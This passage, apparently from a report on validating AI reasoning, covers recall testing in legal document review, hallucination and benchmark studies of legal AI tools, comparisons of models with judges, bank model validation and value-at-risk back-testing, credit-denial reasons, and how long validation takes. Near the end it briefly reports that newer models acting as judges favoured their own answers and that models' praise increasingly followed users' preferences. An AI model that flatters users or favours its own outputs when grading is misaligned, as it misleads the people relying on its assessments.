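A low elusion rate does not by itself mean high recall. If the review had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same sample, with its elusion rate of 0.5%, would imply a recall of 20%, as low as in Blair and Maron's study.

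### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a fuller version of this test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The order covered both manual review and technology-assisted review, in which software learns from examples which documents are likely to be relevant. For reviews using such software, it required a sample of 3,000 documents from three groups. The sample sizes below come from the order, and the other numbers are invented.

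| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 40,000 | 500 | 10 | 800 |
| Set aside by software, unread | 760,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 3,040 |

Estimated recall is 16,000 / (16,000 + 800 + 3,040) = 81%. Each relevant document in the last sample represents 380 in the unread pile, so finding four more in that sample would lower the estimate to 75%.

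A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 documents, mixed together, without seeing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it before, which prevents anchoring. A review done entirely by people faces essentially the same test as one done with software, with the lawyer judging 500 documents the reviewers marked relevant and 2,500 they marked irrelevant.

The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but does not make it a pass mark. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important and new. Missing 4,000 copies of an industry newsletter matters less than missing one email about fixing prices. If many important documents remain, the review continues and the parties repeat the validation as needed. This is a sensible way to handle errors that vary widely in severity, though it leaves more room for argument than a fixed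 threshold.

The protocol has some gaps. The party handing over the documents can choose one of its own lawyers as the expert. The other side receives the relevant, non-privileged documents found in the sample but not those the expert judged irrelevant, so it cannot check that judgement. The recall estimate also excludes any documents that keyword filters removed before the review. If the filters kept only half of the relevant documents, a review with 80% recall would find 40% of the total. The order partly addressed this by letting the other side ask for some people's email to skip the keyword filter.

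The same test can work for a language model that classifies each document as relevant or not, because the calculation uses only the final classifications. But if lawyers rewrite the model's instructions after seeing its mistakes in one sample, they need a new sample to measure recall.

### Errors in legal research tools

Answering a question about the law takes much more legal reasoning than deciding whether a document is relevant. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and use a language model to write an answer from the results. The tools' makers had advertised this method as a way to avoid hallucinations, or invented information. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so they could not pick questions on which the tools had failed.

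An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the three legal AI tools tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly supported, compared with about 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

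Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI, for example, described an old rule on searching cars as good law and cited a California decision that had overturned it. Confirming that the case existed would not have caught this error. Someone had to read the decision, which is why the team marked every answer by hand. Another grader independently re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original marks on 85% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

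These results are out of date because the tests took place in spring 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The team also chose questions to expose weaknesses, including some based on false premises, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools make errors in everyday use. The definition, which requires evaluators to check that a source exists and supports the answer, is the more lasting contribution.

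### The Vals reports

Magesh and colleagues did not measure how often lawyers make similar mistakes. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, added that comparison in two 2025 reports. The February report tested tools from four companies on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers beat the tools at editing contracts and at research in company filings.

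Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR*, tested legal research with 200 questions and model answers from US law firms. Practising lawyers had two weeks to answer the same questions with any resources except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

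The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT matched the 80% average accuracy of the three specialised legal tools but scored six points lower on sources. Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they won by an average of nine. Those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the overall scores put them only five to nine points ahead. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on some other basis, so the overall scores are a safer guide.

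Even the overall gap may partly reflect style. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have left out points in the reference answers that a colleague would not have needed. Only scores of zero went to a third marker, who could raise them but not lower them. The AI products had more zeros than the lawyers, so this check probably helped the AI products slightly more.

Companies can also withdraw their products before publication. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, the published scores will make legal AI as a whole look better than it is. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

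### Asking law professors which answer they prefer

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose between answers instead of marking them against a key, because many legal questions have no single correct answer. Sixteen professors of contract law wrote answers to 40 questions of the kind students bring to office hours. They made 2,918 blinded comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and all 16 chose AI answers more often than their colleagues' answers. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers.

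The two systems tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, date from 2025. The researchers later ranked newer models using an automated grader that they had checked against the professors' choices. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the professors' average.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more often than their overall preference for the AI would produce by chance. The evidence is weak on most of the questions. If two professors each picked the AI at random 76% of the time, they would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). The professors actually agreed on 77% of pairs for questions about policy, but only 65% to 68% for the other three types.

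Longer answers also tended to win, although length and other measurable features of style did not fully explain the AI advantage. The study is good evidence that models can write explanations that law professors like, but weaker evidence that they can advise clients, who may lose money if a well-written answer is wrong. The questions in *PRBench* are closer to client advice.

### Language models and federal judges

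Judges' decisions are one possible reference standard for legal reasoning. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

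The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran reworded the prompt to try to make the model behave more like the judges, but this didn't work.

Posner described a further experiment in a 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

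Both experiments are narrow because they used a single dispute. With 31 judges and four versions of the appeal, only about eight judges would have decided each version. Running a model hundreds of times on that dispute would show how consistent it is, but not whether it would treat other kinds of case the same way.

### Is a model that follows precedent more strictly in error?

The war crimes experiment is an altered-case test like those used in medicine. If a defendant's likeability should not affect an appeal, GPT-4o passed the test and the judges failed it. If the judges' decisions were used as the reference standard, GPT-4o would instead be marked down because likeability did not affect its decisions.

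One argument for the judges is that no rule can anticipate every case, so a good judge sometimes has to depart from the obvious reading to avoid an unjust result. Posner points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. The comparison gives the argument some support, but students are unready to be judges for many reasons, and they could still be right about how much weight precedent deserves.

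The argument for the model is that people who did the same thing should be treated the same. Mercy is accepted in sentencing, but it is harder to justify letting a defendant's appeal depend on how likeable they seem in the case file. The judges' inconsistency about which law applied is also hard to call wisdom where it resulted from factual mistakes.

Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o's strict adherence to precedent is an error, because that depends on an older disagreement about what judges should do. In a validation, the answer depends on what the system is for. A lawyer who wants to know how a court is likely to rule needs a model that predicts real judges' decisions, including the effect of their sympathies, so GPT-4o's strictness would be an error. A research tool that reports what the law is should follow precedent even where judges do not. For a system that decides cases,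 people would first have to agree on how much discretion it should have, which testing cannot settle.

Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, so the views of ordinary people may sometimes be a better reference than those of a panel of lawyers. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports on a study that compared chatbots with people on such judgements. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed what the article calls "worrisome trends".

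### What slows validation in law

Legal case sets are expensive to label because experts can disagree about the right answers. Vals AI let its markers use discretion when a law firm's reference answer seemed incomplete or slightly wrong. This makes the marking of good answers fairer, but the scores depend more on who does the marking. When no court has settled a question, evaluators may have to accept opposite conclusions and mark only the arguments.

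Differences between jurisdictions make validation more work. An answer that is right in Texas may be wrong in Ohio, and 200 questions spread evenly across the 50 states would provide only four for each. In the Vals study, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Everyone had trouble with the single question that asked for the law in all 50 states. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited too few authoritative sources, one legal tool relied on an incomplete summary, and another timed out.

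The most realistic test material is often privileged, meaning the law protects it as confidential communication between lawyers and their clients. A firm cannot simply give client files to outside graders, so evaluators mostly use questions written for the test, which have the same drawbacks as written medical cases.

A correct label can also become wrong when the law changes. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test to abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The response would have been correct under an answer key written a year before that ruling. Evaluators therefore have to recheck their labels whenever a court or legislature changes the rule.

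No single body approves legal AI tools the way the FDA authorises medical devices. Individual courts and bar associations set their own rules. These mostly cover how lawyers and court staff may use AI, rather than how accurate it must be. In a March 2026 survey of federal judges, about a third allowed or encouraged AI use in their chambers, 20% formally banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

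Because no body has to approve these tools, vendors have little obligation to let outsiders test them. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI tool three times, and granted it only after they had published their first results. A law firm choosing a tool can use any independent tests that exist, but it will probably learn more by running the tool on research questions its own lawyers have recently answered and having those lawyers check every source.

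## How is AI reasoning validated in finance?

Unlike law firms, banks have supervisors who examine how they validate their models. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much a portfolio could lose and spot fraudulent payments. Most of these models predict something measurable, so a bank can eventually compare the prediction with what happened instead of relying on expert opinion. This comparison works well for daily trading losses but much less well for loans.

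### The three parts of bank model validation

From 2011, large US banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Validation still has three parts, which can be illustrated with a model that predicts whether small businesses will repay their loans.

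Validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its assumptions, its data and the choices its developers made. They might ask whether data on loans from a decade of low interest rates can predict repayment when rates are high. When a machine-learning model has no theory to examine, validators can compare it with other models or use tools that estimate which inputs matter.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with results. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank checks whether the gap exceeds a limit it has already set, and may then adjust or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

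All three depend on what the guidance calls effective challenge, which is criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validators can be the bank's own staff, who are independent of the developers but not of the bank. Doctronic's reviewing physicians in Utah had a similar conflict of interest.

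The guidance also recommends checking expert judgement against outcomes when a model's design relies on that judgement. Most medical validations measure the model against expert judgement, whereas this approach measures both against later outcomes.

SR 26-2 sets no accuracy threshold and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it also rescinded a 1997 bulletin from one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), on examining credit scoring models.

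### What covers generative AI?

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) because both are new and changing quickly, but it still covers other kinds of machine learning. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional model that calculates an applicant's probability of default, but not to a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under the general expectations for all their activities. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models, but criticizes the agencies for not replacing it.

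In November 2026, the OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap. *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls can depend on what would happen if the system failed and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

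The OCC's framework for banks covers testing, human review and independent challenge. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Thresholds can vary with the use, so two banks could accept different error rates for the same task.

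State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide for inspecting AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Back-testing a 99% loss estimate

The international rules for trading risk contain a much more precise test. Each day, a bank estimates the loss it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, known as the 99% value-at-risk. Back-testing counts the breaches, which are days when the loss was larger than the estimate. A sound model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year.

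The number will vary by chance. If breaches are independent, the probability that a sound model produces five or more is:

P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

This comes to 10.8%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the equivalent probabilities for models that underestimate risk. The Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervisors, concluded that no single cut-off would both pass sound models and fail poor ones, so it uses three zones.

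| Share of days the model's estimate really covers | Green: 0 to 4 breaches | Amber: 5 to 9 | Red: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many breaches as it should, yet a bank using it avoids any penalty 43.9% of the time. The first stage of Legion Health's pilot in Utah has the same weakness, because it also allows four failures in 250. The main difference is that Legion fails on the fifth disagreement, whereas a bank with a fifth breach faces a modest penalty and further questions.

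The penalty is a higher multiplier on the capital the bank must hold against losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the multiplier at 1.50 in the green zone, rising from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and at 2.00 in the red zone, where supervisors can also ban the model.

The first increase in the multiplier, from 1.50 to 1.70, roughly corrects the apparent error when a model has five breaches in 250 days. That many breaches suggest that its loss estimates cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a 99% loss estimate is about 13% larger than a 98% one, and 1.70 is about 13% more than 1.50. Real markets produce more extreme losses than a normal distribution would, which the Committee also took into account when it set the multipliers.

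Sound models still get penalised fairly often. Over five separate years, a bank with a sound model has about a 43% chance of landing in the amber zone at least once. The true figure may be higher, because the bank must count breaches in two ways and use the larger number. One count uses its actual results, and the other assumes its positions had not changed since the previous evening. Days with missing data also count as breaches.

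Breaches often cluster during a market crisis, so the test's 250 days provide less information than 250 independent cases. The test also counts a loss just above the estimate the same as one ten times larger. A model that greatly exaggerates risk will pass easily.

A second test partly checks whether a model gets its results for the right reasons. It compares a trading desk's daily profits and losses as calculated by its risk model and by the bank's full pricing system. Suppose a desk trades options, whose value depends on how much markets are expected to move, but its risk model leaves this out. The desk could have few breaches in a calm year, but the two sets of daily results would diverge. If their rank correlation falls below 0.70, the desk can no longer use its own model to calculate capital.

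The Committee's standards take effect only where national authorities adopt them. For example, Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA) includes the same zones in its rulebook, under *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*.

### Why credit decisions are slow to validate

Back-testing works because every daily estimate gets a result by the next day, whatever the bank decided. Loan results take much longer. If a lender counts borrowers as in default when they fall three months behind within a year of borrowing, it has to wait until the end of 2028 for the last results on loans made throughout 2027.

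A lender may have few defaults to use when validating a credit model. If 5% of borrowers default, 1,000 loans produce only about 50 defaults, and the estimated default rate has a margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the same economy affects all the borrowers. If a model did well while unemployment was low, adding more loans from the same year won't show how it performs in a recession.

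Missed first payments give a faster signal. They can reveal fraud or overstated income, but they are little help in identifying borrowers who will lose their jobs eight months later.

### Comparing a model with human underwriters

The missing outcomes of refused applicants are a harder problem than the delay. Suppose a model and a bank's underwriters (the staff who decide whether to lend) each judge the same 1,000 applications. Both approve 600, but not the same 600, and the bank follows the underwriters' decisions.

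| Underwriters | Model | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 500 | 15 |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | 15 |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 300 | Unknown |

The underwriters' loans have a default rate of 5% (30 of 600). Among loans with known outcomes, those the model would have approved have a default rate of 3% (15 of 500). The model looks better, but this comparison reflects the 15 defaults it would have avoided and not any defaults on loans it would have made to applicants the underwriters rejected.

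The answer depends on the 100 people whom only the model would have approved. If 10 of them defaulted, the model's default rate would be 25/600, or 4.2%, which is better than the underwriters'. If 30 defaulted, it would be 7.5%. The two rates would be equal at 15 defaults, and the bank's records don't show whether the actual number would be higher or lower than that.

A bank could estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar incomes and debts, but this probably favours the model too. An underwriter may have refused someone because of a fact that is not in the data, such as the bankruptcy of the applicant's main customer. Refused applicants would then default more often than approved ones with the same recorded data. Treating every refusal as correct instead penalises the model for approving good borrowers whom the underwriters refused.

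The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. This can be expensive. If the bank lends $5,000 each to 200 such people and 20% default without repaying anything, it loses $200,000. It also has to consider whether it is harming borrowers by giving them loans they cannot afford. Records from other lenders are cheaper, but the terms of those loans may differ, and the records don't cover people whom every lender refused.

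A bank can also test a model using differences between underwriters, if it assigns applications to them at random. Suppose a lenient underwriter approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 600 of another 1,000. The bank can have the model remove the 200 loans it rates riskiest from the lenient underwriter's 800, then compare defaults among the remaining 600 with defaults among the strict underwriter's 600, since the outcomes of all these loans are known.

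If the model's group had 24 defaults and the strict underwriter's had 30, the model's default rate would be 4% and the underwriter's 5%, but chance could easily explain that gap. Detecting a real difference of one percentage point with 80% power would take about 6,700 loans in each group. The method also tests the model only on applicants the lenient underwriter approved, so it cannot show how the model would handle the 200 who were rejected.

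### Why lenders must give reasons

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing someone credit, whereas in medicine a model's stated reasoning is mostly useful as evidence about its answer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give the main reasons. These must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

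An applicant who knows the real reason can correct a mistake in their records or improve their chances next time. A vague or false reason may lead them to spend months fixing the wrong thing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2023), explained in a circular that lenders using AI cannot pick from the sample reasons on its forms if none of them is accurate. In May 2025 it withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

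The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes references to disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. Lenders may therefore have less legal incentive to test for such effects, though it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

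From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Testing whether the reasons are accurate

A lender can test the reasons given for a refusal by changing facts in the application, much as researchers do with medical cases. Suppose an applicant scores 590, below the cut-off of 620, and the refusal letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The lender changes one fact at a time to a value typical of approved applicants.

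| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments fall from 45% to 30% of income | 624 | Approve |
| Two recent missed payments removed | 611 | Refuse |
| Credit history lengthens from 3 to 8 years | 594 | Refuse |

Credit history accounts for only four points, so the letter is inaccurate. It should have named the applicant's debts first and the missed payments second. The size of the change in score matters more than whether the decision flips, because an applicant who scores 500 might be refused even after any one of these improvements.

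The results depend partly on which applicants are used for comparison. The missed payments might matter more than the debts if the comparison is with applicants who barely passed instead of typical approved ones. Facts can also interact, as when a model penalises missed payments heavily only if debts are high. Lenders should therefore choose the comparison in advance and test some changes together.

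A language model needs closer checking because it can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision. Suppose it refuses an applicant and cites high debts, but approves the same application when the lender changes only the postcode. The stated reason would then be wrong, and the postcode may be a proxy for race. Running each version several times helps separate a real effect from random variation.

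A safer design is to have a language model extract facts from the documents and a simpler scoring model make the decision. The lender can then calculate the reasons directly from the score. The study of cardiovascular risk used a similar division, and agreement with cardiologists rose when a formula replaced the language models' own judgement. A decision can still be unsound even if the reasons given for it are accurate. For example, a lender could truthfully report that it refused someone because of a factor that does not predict repayment.

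### The EU's rules for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not define as a number. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

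A lender that wants a full year of repayment data by December 2027 would have to use loans made by December 2026.

### Expert-graded tests of financial analysis

Much financial work, such as explaining a company's accounts or advising on how to manage its cash, has no single outcome to predict, so experts have to grade the answers, as in medicine and law. *PRBench* is probably the broadest finance test with published criteria. The best model had scored 59.5% on it by late 2026, but there are no published scores for finance professionals on the same tasks.

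OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people and includes financial analysts, but its 220 graded tasks average only five per occupation. Five tasks are too few to distinguish a model that wins 30% of the time from one that wins 70%, so GDPval's overall result is weak evidence about financial analysis.

Past cases are also risky to use, because a model's training data may include their outcomes. If a model trained in 2026 is tested on whether a bank should have lent to a retailer in 2023, its training data may include news of the retailer's later bankruptcy. Removing the company's name helps only partly, since distinctive sales figures can identify it. Human analysts may remember the bankruptcy too, so the comparison could unfairly favor either the model or the analysts.

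New cases avoid this problem. A bank could give current corporate loan applications to a model and several credit analysts, and record each recommendation before anyone sees the others. Other analysts would then grade the reasoning without knowing who wrote it, and a year or more later the bank could check the predictions for the loans it made.

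## Why does validation take so long, and how long does it stay valid?

Lenders wait a year or more to find out whether borrowers repay, and medical outcomes can take longer. Waiting for outcomes is only one part of a validation. The table gives rough planning estimates for a study of 1,000 patient records from a few hospitals. Only the last row comes from official data.

| Step | Time | What makes it longer |
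|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the protocol | 1 to 3 months | Disputes over the reference standard or the accuracy threshold |
| Ethics approval and access to records | 2 to 6 months | Several hospitals, each with its own committee |
| Collecting cases | Days to years | Rare conditions |
| Labelling | 5 months | Long cases, busy specialists |
| Waiting for outcomes | None to several years | Slow diseases |
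| Analysis | 2 to 4 months | Missing data, disputed cases |
| Official review | 2 to 5 months | Questions from the regulator |

These steps add up to 12–23 months, even if the records already exist and nobody has to wait for outcomes. Some steps can overlap, but experts cannot start labelling until the hospitals release the records.

The last row covers three recent US devices that calculate drug doses. All three used the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses, 85 days after submission, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry. It cleared Medtronic's MiniMed Go app in 63 days, and 510k Database's *K254102 Glucommander* reports 159 days for a hospital software company's product.

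### The labelling sum

Suppose three experts each judge 1,000 cases and spend 20 minutes on each one:

1,000 × 3 × 20 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours

Ten experts who each give five hours a week would need 20 weeks. If the three judges disagree on 200 cases and discuss each for ten minutes, the discussions add 100 hours, or two weeks.

Validation time depends mostly on how long each judgement takes. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, nurses took about 43 seconds to choose a specialty for each short case. At that speed, 3,000 judgements would take 36 hours. GDPval's graders needed roughly an hour for each comparison of professional work, and at an hour each, 3,000 judgements would take 60 weeks.

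Validation takes far longer for rare harms. To show that a system causes a particular harm in no more than 1 in 5,000 cases, a hospital needs about 15,000 cases without that harm, by the rule of three. At 50 eligible cases a day, collecting them takes 300 days. Labelling them all in the way described above would take the ten experts almost six years. The hospital would therefore probably have only one expert check each case, for five minutes, which would take 25 weeks.

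Even a fairly safe system would often fail this test. One that causes the harm in 1 in 10,000 cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 cases without causing it. Proving an improvement takes even more cases. A randomised trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000.

### MASAI from start to finish

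The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how long it can take to measure what a system misses. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found by screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two years of follow-up for the last women enrolled would have ended in December 2024. *The Lancet* published the final results on 31 January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

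Some results came sooner. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes two early analyses. In an interim report from 2023, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the other analysis, it raised the number of cancers detected by 29%. Neither could show how many cancers AI-supported screening had missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
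|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the 1.20 allowed by the researchers' 20% non-inferiority margin. With half as many women and the same ratio, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

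Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure and had higher sensitivity.

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI led to roughly 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screen or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding out how many would require even longer follow-up.

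### How old are the models in published studies?

Language models change much faster than a trial like MASAI can run. OpenAI released o1-preview, the model in most of the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, on 12 September 2024. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026 (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). By then the model was 595 days old and no longer available. OpenAI had given developers three months' notice of its removal in April 2025 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*), and Microsoft had retired it on 28 July 2025 (Microsoft, *Model retirements*).

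The experiments were quick. The team released an early version of the paper in December 2024, so about 16 of the 19 months came afterwards. Over that time, the model's reported success rate with emergency patients on arrival changed only from 65.8% to 67.1%, although the team toned down its conclusions. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang in 2026 that "we've largely moved on with our research".

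This lag is fairly typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. That median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic handled by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs on models less than two months old. Hospitals probably switch more slowly than web developers.

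Researchers could avoid some of the delay by choosing newer models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 records and found that randomised trials tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than other studies did. But among studies of models still under development, trials did not test older models than other studies did. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of the research. The second comparison may understate the effect of slow research, because it excludes trials that ran so long that the developer discontinued the model.

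### Are old results still useful?

Critics argue against relying on such studies because they describe products nobody uses any more. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave wrong health advice. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which had newer rivals by the time the study was published. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, criticises an April 2026 paper for claiming in general that students outperform generative AI when it had tested only GPT-4o. He recommends releasing results before peer review.

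A good study can also teach us how to evaluate models. Reiter (2026) argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that performance figures last a few months, but that these lessons last longer. His example is the finding that simulated users are a poor substitute for real people. Findings about people can also outlast a model. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often ignored good warnings, and a more accurate model would not necessarily change that.

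Defenders of older studies also treat the results as a floor, assuming that newer models will do at least as well. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings, many of them about weaknesses, on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures such as inventing citations or miscounting letters, which supports the assumption for basic abilities.

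Two of the three effects that grew stronger matter for validation. Models acting as judges favoured their own answers more than before, and models' praise followed the user's preferences more closely. A hospital that relied on an old test for either problem would underestimate it.

Newer models can also score lower on a whole task. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored lower than GPT-5 on *PRBench*'s legal questions. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models were better on average but varied so much that release date did not reliably predict clinical performance.

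Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's success rate on a test about prime numbers dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had become less capable, since slightly different prompts could bring the ability back. Even so, a clinic that kept its old prompt would still have received wrong answers. The floor is therefore a reasonable expectation for models in general, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of a particular replacement.

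### What can change after approval

A validation applies to one version of a model, given particular instructions and used on a particular group of patients under the guidelines of the time. It has no fixed expiry date, but a change to any of these can make it outdated.

Even knowing which version a study tested can be difficult. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of commercial eye-imaging systems clearly reported the version. A supplier may also update a language model without the hospital changing anything, or the hospital may add a line to the prompt that fixes one problem but creates another.

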